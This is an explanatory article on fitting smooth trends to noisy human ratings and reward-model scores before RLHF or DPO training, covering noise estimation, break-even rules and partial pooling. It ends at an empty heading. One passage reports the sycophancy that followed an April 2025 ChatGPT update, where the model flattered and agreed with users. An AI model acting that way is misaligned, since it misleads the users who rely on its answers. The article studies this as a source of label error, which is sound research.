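# Fitting smooth trends to noisy ratings and reward-model scores before training

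## Noisy labels and what fitting a trend to them means

Fitting a trend to noisy labels is a way to reduce the noise in judgements of an AI model's outputs before a model learns from them. Developers of language models pay people to rate answers, and the ratings vary. Two people may give the same answer a 4 and a 6, and one of them may give it a 5 a week later. The developer may have reason to think that quality follows a simple pattern, such as rising steadily as answers become more detailed and then falling once they ramble. In that case, a smooth curve fitted to the ratings may be closer to the truth than the ratings themselves, and the developer can train on the curve instead.

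Statisticians have long smoothed data in this way, but in AI training the smoothed scores become a target. An optimiser pushes the model towards whatever scores highly, so errors in the scores can become part of the model's behaviour.

### Ratings, choices and scores

A *label* is any judgement that goes into training. A person can give one answer a number on a fixed scale (a rating) or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise choice). Labels can also come from a *reward model*, which developers train on human preferences to give any response a numerical score. These scores are easy to produce in bulk. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrected about 300,000 of them, for five responses to each of some 60,000 instructions, and used the corrected scores to decide which responses should count as preferred.

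Developers mostly train on pairwise choices. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on relative rankings is common practice and that ratings are often kept as metadata. Many interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale from "slightly" to "much", but developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, attribute this to the standard mathematical model of preferences, which represents only a winner and a loser.

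Ratings and choices mostly agree, but a coarse rating scale loses distinctions that people can see when they compare answers side by side. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and choices for the same responses, with three to five annotators per pair. The strength of preference between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating on the five-point scale, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

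Several people often label the same item. The *raw label* is the plain average of their labels, or the label as collected if there is only one.

### From judgement to policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn labels into model behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the standard procedure with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the resulting models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is called the *policy*. It answered about 31,000 further prompts without human involvement, the reward model scored each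 answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the policy to raise its scores. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

So in that final stage, the policy learns from the reward model's estimates of human judgements rather than from the judgements themselves, and the reward model passes on whatever it learned from its labels, including mistakes. Developers also tend to run the loop more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing. An error in one round can therefore affect the answers that raters see in the next.

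A developer can also train the reward model on ratings by ordinary regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the human rating. On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues got 93.0 from a model they trained on helpfulness ratings and 92.7 from the best of the models they trained on choices alone. This gap is too small to show that either format is clearly better. Regression has a practical advantage for smoothing because its target is a number, which a developer can replace with a smoothed value.

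### The Bradley-Terry model

Choices need an extra step, because a win or a loss is not a score. The Bradley-Terry model supplies it by assuming that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose (the winner), and $y_l is the one that lost. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Under this model, raters therefore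 sometimes choose the worse response even when the scores are perfect.

To train a reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the log-loss over $n$ labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The subscript $i$ runs over the pairs. A pair adds about 0.05 to the sum before averaging if the reward model already scores the chosen response three points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores the chosen response three points below. The larger loss pushes the reward model to correct its mistakes, but it also makes wrong labels harmful. When a rater clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, the loss is large even if the reward model ranked the pair correctly, and training pulls its scores towards the wrong label.

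Both formulas depend only on differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt, since the model only compares responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another may therefore differ only because the prompts have different zero points, with no difference in quality. This matters when plotting scores from many prompts on one chart and drawing a line through them.

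Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning stage: earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before that stage. A number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

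$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising term. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and so cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry log-loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which for a single pair is

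$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair gets more weight the more wrongly the policy currently orders it. A reversed label on an easy pair therefore gets close to full weight, much as it does with a reward model. DPO also produces no intermediate scores to inspect or repair, so any smoothing has to be applied to the labels before training starts.

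### Noise and systematic error

Two kinds of error get into labels, and they call for different treatment. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which keeps the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Its average over many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error, in the matching definition from JCGM, stays constant or varies predictably when one repeats the measurement. For a single item this gives

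raw label = true value + systematic error + noise

where *noise* is random label error that averages out over repeated independent labels, and *systematic error* depends on some feature of the item or the rater and does not average out.

A tired rater who skims a good answer and gives it a 3 adds noise to the ratings. The next rater is as likely to be too generous, so with enough raters the errors cancel out.

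An update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025 illustrates systematic error. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. User feedback can favour agreeable answers. If users each slightly prefer answers that agree with them, their average rating has the same bias, and collecting more clicks only measures that bias more precisely.

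The same cause can produce either kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If the shifts are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra noise, and their effect shrinks as the data grow. If stressful conditions persist and push judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias, and it can enter the reward model. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and doesn't measure how often it happens, but the distinction applies to any influence on raters.

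The two are hard to tell apart in real data. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The paper mentions two possible explanations. Annotators may favour the response they read last, which would be a systematic error, or stronger models may happen to have written more of the second responses, in which case the labels are right.

A typical reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so you learn nothing about the score's error by scoring the response again, even if scores look erratic from one response to the next.

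### Ten levels of detail

One example, with illustrative figures, is used throughout. A developer wants a model to explain well how household devices work, but does not know how much detail it should give. The developer prepares ten answers with increasing detail, from a single sentence at level 1 to several pages at level 10. Four people rate each answer from 1 to 7. Ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1.2, so a single rating is typically about a point away from the answer's long-run average.

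The developer now has ten raw labels, each the average of four ratings. Plotted against level of detail, they might rise, dip at level 4, jump at level 5, flatten and then decline. Some of that shape is real, but chance differences in who rated what also contribute to it.

The *covariate* is the measured property of an item that we plot the labels against, which here is level of detail. A *trend* is a curve with few parameters that gives the expected label at each value of the covariate. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three. The height of the curve at level 4 is the *fitted value* for the level-4 answer, and the *residual* is the raw label minus the fitted value.

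Even a perfect fitting procedure may miss the true values, because they may not follow the shape of the chosen curve. If the level-4 answer contains a factual mistake, it deserves a lower rating than the answers on either side, but a gentle curve cannot dip at that level alone. *Misfit* is the gap between the true values and the curve of the chosen family that fits them best. (Statisticians call this bias, as in the bias-variance trade-off, but "misfit" avoids confusion with the biases of raters.) A residual mixes noise and misfit, so when the level-4 label falls below the curve, the developer cannot tell from that residual alone whether the four raters were harsh or the answer was bad.

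The proposal is to train on the ten fitted values instead of the ten averages. This assumes that quality changes gradually with detail. If it does, the ratings at levels 3 and 5 carry information about level 4. A fitted curve uses that information, whereas the plain averages treat each level separately. But if quality jumps at the level where an answer first includes the step that makes the explanation work, the curve spreads the jump across several levels, and the model learns from systematically wrong labels. The obvious alternative is to collect more ratings, which doesn't require assuming gradual change but is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000.

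Fitting a smooth curve does not, however, remove a systematic error that changes gradually with detail. If raters reward long answers because length looks like effort, the error rises smoothly from level 1 to level 10, and the curve reproduces it.

Huang and colleagues fit a curve of that kind in order to remove it. They write a reward model's score as a true reward plus an error that depends only on one measurable feature of the response, such as its length, and they too assume that this error varies slowly. They fit a smooth curve of score against the feature and subtract it, which in effect leaves the residuals. Subtracting the whole curve also assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average, and therefore that the whole trend is error.

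In the ten-level example, the developer would use the same chart in the opposite way, keeping the fitted values and discarding the residuals. The developer can't determine from the fit alone which to keep. The curve would look the same whether people rate detailed answers higher because the detail helped them or because the length impressed them, so the developer needs evidence beyond the ten averages to find out which is true.

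## Measuring how noisy the labels are

To find out how much of the unevenness in the ten averages is chance, the developer needs several independent labels for the same items, because differences between labels for one item can't come from the item. The developer can use the size of those differences to help decide whether a fitted trend will be more accurate than the raw labels.

### Ratings

The developer draws a random subset of answers and has several people rate each one without seeing each other's scores. Choosing only disputed answers would make the labels look noisier than they are.

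Some raters are more generous than others, so the next step is to remove each rater's average offset. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$, then

$$y_{ij} = t_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ is the item's level across raters, $b_j$ is the rater's offset and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Here are some invented ratings from three people who each rated the same three answers:

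| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Level 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Level 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater's average | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Offset | +1 | −1 | 0 | |

Rater A scores a point above the overall average and rater B a point below. After subtracting the offsets, the level-3 ratings become 5, 3 and 4, which differ from their average by 1, −1 and 0. The developer squares these differences for all the answers, adds them up and divides:

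$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{(I-1)(J-1)}\sum_{i,j}\big(y_{ij} - \bar y_i - \hat b_j\big)^2$$

Here $I$ is the number of items, $J$ the number of raters, $\bar y_i$ the average rating of item $i$, and $\hat b_j$ the estimated offset of rater $j$. The squares add up to 6. The divisor is 4 rather than 9 because the averages and offsets come from the same nine ratings. This gives a variance of 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.2. If we didn't remove the offsets, the variance would be 2.0.

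The variance of an answer's average rating is the variance of a single rating divided by the number of ratings. With a single-rating variance of 1.5 and four ratings per answer, that is 1.5/4, or about 0.38, so each average is typically off by about 0.6 points. A half-point dip at level 4 could easily be chance.

Nine ratings are far too few to estimate the noise variance reliably. If the noise is roughly normal, 100 answers with the same three raters give the variance to within about 10% (one standard error). When raters don't all rate the same answers, the developer should estimate each answer's level and each rater's offset together by least squares, since a rater who happened to receive bad answers would otherwise look harsh. This requires raters to have some answers in common.

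The offsets also affect the final labels. If the same four people rate all ten levels, their offsets shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If different people rate different levels, the offsets add to the noise unless the developer subtracts them first. Without that subtraction, the variance of an average of four ratings would be 0.5 in the example.

Pooling also assumes that the noise is about the same size for every item. Raters may agree on a one-sentence answer but differ on a long one, so it's worth computing the variance separately for short and long answers.

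How much annotators disagree also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators also rated some pairs a second time, after a delay and in reversed order, and rated some pairs of identical responses as an attention check. These checks help separate careless or unstable ratings from differences between people.

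### Pairwise choices

For choices, the quantity to estimate is the *flip rate* $e$, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Nobody observes the true preference, but the developer can have two people judge the same pairs and count how often they agree. If both err independently with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

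$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 65% implies a flip rate of about 0.23. With 400 doubly labelled pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.19 to 0.27.

Real agreement rates are in this range. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6% agreement among labelers at OpenAI, which implies a flip rate of 0.16. It also cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. That implies a flip rate of about 0.25 if both groups err equally often, or 0.37 for the crowd workers if the researchers were always right.

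When raters make the same mistakes, the estimated flip rate is too low. Suppose that on 10% of the pairs both raters choose a worse answer because it is long, and on the rest each errs independently 20% of the time. They agree on 71% of pairs, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 17%, but 28% of the labels are actually wrong. Comparing a sample of labels with careful expert judgements might reveal the problem, if the experts don't make the same mistakes.

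A mixture of easy and hard pairs has the same effect. If raters never err on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of 0.15, but the actual average is 0.25. The Bradley-Terry model implies some variation in flip rates, because close pairs produce more reversals than lopsided ones.

Real differences of opinion make the estimate too high. If 70% of people firmly prefer one answer and 30% firmly prefer the other, two random raters agree 58% of the time and the formula gives a flip rate of 0.30, even though nobody made a mistake. Such cases are common. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 150 examples from six preference datasets. Their annotators judged that 106 of the prompts had more than one correct answer.

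Asking the same person twice partly separates noise from differences of opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the two sessions' errors were independent, this would imply a flip rate of 0.20, none of it due to disagreement between people. When the first preference was slight, participants repeated it in only 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The paper's model tests used only the strong preferences.

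However, a person can make the same error consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person would pass any test of consistency while answering a different question from the one the developer intended.

### Reward-model scores

A reward model normally returns the same score for the same response, so the developer needs another way to get repeated measurements. The most direct way is to train the model several times on the same data with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the layer that produces the score. The developer then scores the same responses with every copy and compares the scores.

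The calculation for ratings also works for reward-model scores if each copy of the reward model is treated as a rater. Removing each copy's average offset is essential here because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. To compare responses across many prompts, the developer should subtract the average separately for each prompt or use the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. If training will use a single copy's scores, the developer shouldn't divide the variance by the number of copies, since that would give the variance of the copies' average score.

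Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, gave ten identically configured reward models the same short answer to the question of who created Superman, and the scores differed widely. Scores also varied on RewardBench's chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sets. For human-preferred responses, the variance across the ten models ranged from about 3 to 14, with a median above 3 on every set. A variance of 3 means a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1.7-point lead gives a response an 85% chance of being preferred.

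Different zero points could explain some of this spread without affecting any ranking. Banerjee and colleagues also looked at the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If only the zero points differed, all ten models would give the same gap for a pair, but the gaps varied substantially.

Banerjee and colleagues made the ten models by partly training one model based on Gemma-2B, freezing its main body and training ten separate output layers on top of it. Complete retrainings could differ more, because the body would vary too. However, the output layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. The experiment shows that scores can depend heavily on arbitrary training choices, but its variances don't transfer to other reward models.

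Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained ten reward models, in their case on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between responses, with the training data in a different random order each time. For pair $i$, they took the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under each model $m$, written $d_{i,m}$, and computed the mean and standard deviation over the $M = 10$ models:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

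The standard deviation measures the noise that training adds. The mean was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means that on average the models preferred the response the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on the annotator's choice. To check whether a negative mean indicates a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean and in 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 also makes mistakes and may share some with the reward models, but a difference this large suggests that many labels with a strongly negative mean are wrong.

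A score can be wrong even when its standard deviation is small, because all ten models learn from the same labels and can learn the same error. Retraining each model on a new random sample of the labelled pairs, drawn with replacement, also captures the variation that comes from which labels the developer happened to collect. It still won't reveal an error that runs through the whole dataset.

Dropout can produce repeated scores with less compute than retraining the model. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. Leaving it on while scoring gives a slightly different score on each pass, and the spread of those scores is a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. This only works if the model has dropout layers, and the result depends on the dropout rate. A developer who relies on this estimate should compare it with the spread of scores from a few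 retrained models.

### Published noise levels

It would be convenient to look up the noise level of a dataset instead of measuring it, but the published figures count different things.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of training reward models that leaves out suspicious labels. It gives the widest range of noise estimates, with 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes. These are the shares of samples that Cleanlab flagged, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Cleanlab can flag a correct label that the classifier fails to predict and miss an error that the classifier has learned.

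The label format may also explain part of the range. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. Pan and colleagues' method classifies each response on its own, so a good response that lost to a slightly better one would look mislabelled. If 47.77% of the SHP labels were actually flipped, the labels would be almost worthless.

Some estimates of label noise compare human labels with a known reward. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human choices between recorded movements of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The choices contradicted the task's true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. They call this noise, but purely random errors can't push the expected rate above 50%, because someone who chooses at random is right half the time. Unless the excess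 is due to chance, people judged the movements at least partly by something other than the reward formula, so the error is partly systematic.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the results depend on who does the rating. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency systematically pushes ratings in a particular direction. The 18.6% counts changed majorities, so it is a poor guide to how often an individual label is wrong. A prompt with a near-even split can flip when a few raters leave, so the useful comparison is with removing the same number of raters at random.

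*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. If the models' errors were independent, that disagreement rate would correspond to flip rates of only 0.05 to 0.11, since an error by either model can cause a disagreement. But models trained on similar data probably share errors, so the true flip rates could be higher.

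Estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF vary widely with the method used. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers implies a flip rate of about 0.25, while Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples. If the errors are independent, a majority vote needs six or seven times as many raters per pair at a flip rate of 0.39 as at 0.25 to be equally reliable. A developer planning a labelling budget is therefore better off having a few hundred of their own pairs labelled twice than using either estimate.

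## When a fitted trend is more accurate than the raw labels

A fitted trend is more accurate than the raw labels when fitting removes more error from noise than it adds from misfit. A developer who has measured the noise can work out how much misfit is tolerable.

### The break-even rule

Suppose there are $n$ items and each raw label contains independent noise with variance $v$, which the developer has estimated from repeated labels. We ignore systematic error for now, since a smooth curve reproduces a smooth error, which then affects the fitted trend and the raw labels alike. The mean squared error of the raw labels is then $v$.

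In a least-squares fit, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the raw labels, and the weights depend only on the covariate and the chosen family of curves. Fitting the raw labels therefore gives the same result as fitting the true values and the noise separately and adding the two curves. So the error of the fitted values has two parts. One is the misfit, which is the difference between the first curve and the true values, and its mean square across the items is $B^2$. The other is the curve fitted to the noise.

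The second curve is pure error, but it contains only part of the noise. The noise in ten labels is a mixture of ten independent patterns. In one, all the labels shift up or down together. In another they tilt from one end to the other, in a third they bend in the middle, and the remaining seven are increasingly jagged. Each pattern carries the same amount of variance. A parabola can shift, tilt and bend, so it copies the first three patterns and ignores the other seven. In general, a curve with $p$ parameters picks up a fraction $p/n$ of the noise variance. Since the noise has nothing to do with the misfit, the two errors add:

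$$\text{MSE}_{\text{raw}} = v, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{fitted}} = B^2 + \frac{p\,v}{n}$$

The fitted values are more accurate when

$$B^2 < v\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

A curve with as many parameters as items passes through every raw label, so it removes no noise. A flat line has one parameter and removes nearly all the noise, but it gives every answer the same label.

In the ten-level example, a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.2, so its variance is 1.44 and the average of four ratings has $v = 0.36$. A parabola has three parameters, which makes the right-hand side 0.36 × 0.7, or about 0.25. The fitted parabola is therefore more accurate than the raw averages if its root-mean-square misfit is below 0.50 points. This misfit is roughly the typical distance between the true values and the best parabola. The limit falls to 0.16 points with forty ratings per level, where $v$ is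 0.036, and rises to about 1 point with one rating per level.

Trends therefore help most when labels are few. Suppose the root-mean-square misfit is 0.3 points, so that $B^2 = 0.09$. With four ratings per level, the fitted values have a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.108, or about 0.20, against 0.36 for the raw averages. The developer would need seven or eight ratings per level to get raw averages that accurate. With twelve or more ratings per level, the raw averages are more accurate than the fitted values, because extra ratings reduce noise but not the misfit.

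The noise term also shows how to divide a fixed number of ratings among answers. If $k$ people rate each answer, $pv/n$ equals $1.44p/(nk)$, where $nk$ is the total number of ratings. Forty ratings therefore add the same amount of noise to the curve whether they cover ten answers four times or forty answers once. A developer who will train on a trend can rate more answers with fewer people each, apart from a subset with repeated ratings to measure the noise. Rating more answers also makes the curve depend less on any one answer.

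The rule compares average errors across all the items, and the error on an individual item can be very different. A parabola fitted through ten evenly spaced levels reduces the noise from 0.60 points to about 0.26 at level 3, but only to 0.47 at levels 1 and 10, which have neighbours on one side only. A sudden drop in quality can cause a larger error. If the true values followed a parabola except that the level-4 answer was 1.5 points below it, the root-mean-square misfit would be only 0.43, so the fitted curve would still be more accurate overall, but it would rate that answer about 1.2 points too high.

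The residuals mix misfit with noise, so the developer can estimate $B^2$ only by subtracting the noise. The sum of the squared residuals is, on average, $nB^2 + (n-p)v$. At the break-even point this equals $2(n-p)v$, twice what noise alone would produce. In the example, noise alone gives a sum of about 2.5 and the break-even sum is about 5, so a sum well below 5 favours the parabola.

With only ten levels, this check is rough. If the noise is normal, the sum exceeds 5 about one time in twenty even when the parabola fits the true values perfectly. Near the break-even point the check is little better than chance, but the fitted trend and the raw labels have similar errors there anyway. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the parabola in advance. Trying several curves and keeping the one with the smallest residuals leaves more noise in the fitted values than $p$ accounts for,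 which is one reason why choosing $p$ needs its own procedure.

### Partial pooling

The developer doesn't have to choose between the two labels. Partial pooling takes a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the raw label and $1-w$ on the fitted value. If we ignore the small amount of noise in the curve itself, the raw label contributes noise with variance $v$ and the fitted value contributes misfit with mean square $B^2$, so the error of the average is

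$$w^2 v + (1-w)^2 B^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + v}$$

With $B^2 = 0.09$ and $v = 0.36$, the weight on the raw label is 0.2. If the raters' average for the level-4 answer is 4.0 and the curve's value is 5.0, the new label is 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 5.0, or 4.8. Accounting for noise in the curve would raise the best weight to 0.26 but barely change the error.

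The next table gives the mean squared errors for a parabola with $B^2 = 0.09$, including the noise in the curve.

| Ratings per level | Raw averages | Fitted values | Partial pooling | Weight on raw label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.71 |

Combining the raw labels with the fitted trend helps most when the two are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. With a single rating per level, it makes hardly any difference because the raw labels are too noisy to improve the fitted curve much.

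The weight can also differ between answers. If ten people rated one answer and one person rated another, $v$ is 0.144 for the first and 1.44 for the second, so the weights on their raw labels are 0.38 and 0.06. A curve alone treats a well-supported dip and a single harsh rating the same way, whereas pooling keeps more of the well-supported dip.

One of the two standard justifications for this kind of average is empirical Bayes estimation. It assumes that the true values are normally distributed around the curve with variance $B^2$. Bayes' rule then gives the pooled label as the best estimate of an answer's true value. The method is "empirical" because the developer estimates $B^2$ from the same labels instead of assuming it.

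The other comes from Willard James and Charles Stein, who in 1961 published an estimator that works without any assumption about how the true values are scattered. Applied to a fitted curve, it keeps the following fraction of every residual:

$$\hat w = 1 - \frac{(n-p-2)\,v}{\text{RSS}}$$

RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. If the residuals are no larger than noise would produce, $\hat w$ is small and the labels move close to the curve. As the residuals grow beyond that, $\hat w$ approaches 1 and the labels move less. $\hat w$ is zero when the formula gives a negative number. In the ten-level example, an RSS of 2.4 gives a weight of 1 − 1.8/2.4, or 0.25.

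If the noise is normal with a known variance, and there are at least three more items than parameters, the James-Stein labels have a lower expected total error than the raw labels whatever the true values are, even if the curve is badly chosen. If the parabola's misfit were a full point, its fitted values would have an error of 1.11, three times the raw averages' 0.36, but the James-Stein labels would have an error of about 0.33. With a misfit of 0.3 points, the James-Stein labels have an error of about 0.23, which is higher than that of the fitted values alone, because the weight used to combine the raw and fitted values depends on noisy residuals.

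The guarantee applies only to the total error, so an individual answer's label can still become less accurate. An answer whose true quality is far from the curve still gets a label that is too close to it.

### When better labels leave the trained model unchanged

More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better model. Suppose the developer trains the simplest possible learner, one that predicts the rating from the level of detail with a parabola fitted by least squares. Write $P$ for the operation that turns a set of labels $y$ into the fitted values of the best parabola. If the developer smooths the labels first and then trains on the result, the learner computes

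$$P(Py) = Py$$

because the best parabola through points that already lie on a parabola is that same parabola. Mathematicians call $P$ a projection, and projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. The smoothed labels may have half the error of the raw ones, but the trained model is identical, since it would have smoothed the raw labels itself.

The same happens if the learner is simpler than the smoothing curve, such as when it fits a straight line to labels that the developer smoothed with a parabola. Partially pooling the labels doesn't change the outcome either, provided every label has the same weight. The result is similar for pairwise choices. If a developer fits an unpenalised Bradley-Terry model whose scores are a weighted sum of a few features, then refits it to the win probabilities it predicts, the second model has the same scores as the first.

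*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) derives a formula for self-distillation in linear regression, where a second model learns from the first model's predictions. Both models have a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, the two models are identical if the data determine all the coefficients. With it, the second fit shrinks the coefficients further, which reduces the variance due to label noise but increases the bias. Any benefit in this setting therefore comes from the extra shrinkage, which a larger penalty on the first model can sometimes provide just as well.

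Smoothing makes a difference only if the learner is flexible enough to fit noise that the curve leaves out. Reward models and policies are neural networks with far more parameters than a parabola, so they can wrongly learn that level-4 answers are bad when four raters happened to be harsh. But a network trained on thousands of answers also averages over similar ones, especially if it sees each answer only once. The improvement in the labels is therefore best read as an upper limit on the trained model's possible gain in accuracy on those items. The actual gain depends on how much noise the network would have memorised without smoothing.

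Smoothing can also matter when the developer uses labels one at a time, before a learner can average them, most commonly to pick the best response. Huang and colleagues, for example, used their corrected scores to pick preferred responses from sets of five. Suppose five responses are equally good and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring response appears about 0.7 points better than the average response. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averages 1.4 points. Training on that pair as a clear preference teaches the model a difference that doesn't exist.

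The effect grows with the number of candidates. Picking the best-scoring of ten equally good responses gives an apparent lead of 0.9 points, and picking from a hundred gives 1.5. When the responses differ in quality, part of the lead is real. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.6, the best-scoring of five responses appears to lead by about 1.0 point, and half of that is real. With perfect scores, the chosen response would have a real lead of 0.7.

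Pulling all five scores towards their average by the same factor corrects the size of the lead but leaves the order unchanged. This helps if the developer trains on the size of the difference, but not if the data record only which response won. Smoothing can change the winner only if the fitted values or the weights differ between responses.

A trend gives responses different fitted values only when their covariates differ. If the developer selects by fitted value alone, they will always choose the response closest to the peak of the curve, even if raters noticed an error in it. If all five responses have the same level of detail, their fitted values are equal, so the developer can't use the curve to choose between them. Partial pooling reduces both problems because it still uses the raw score.

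### Formulas that imitate human judges

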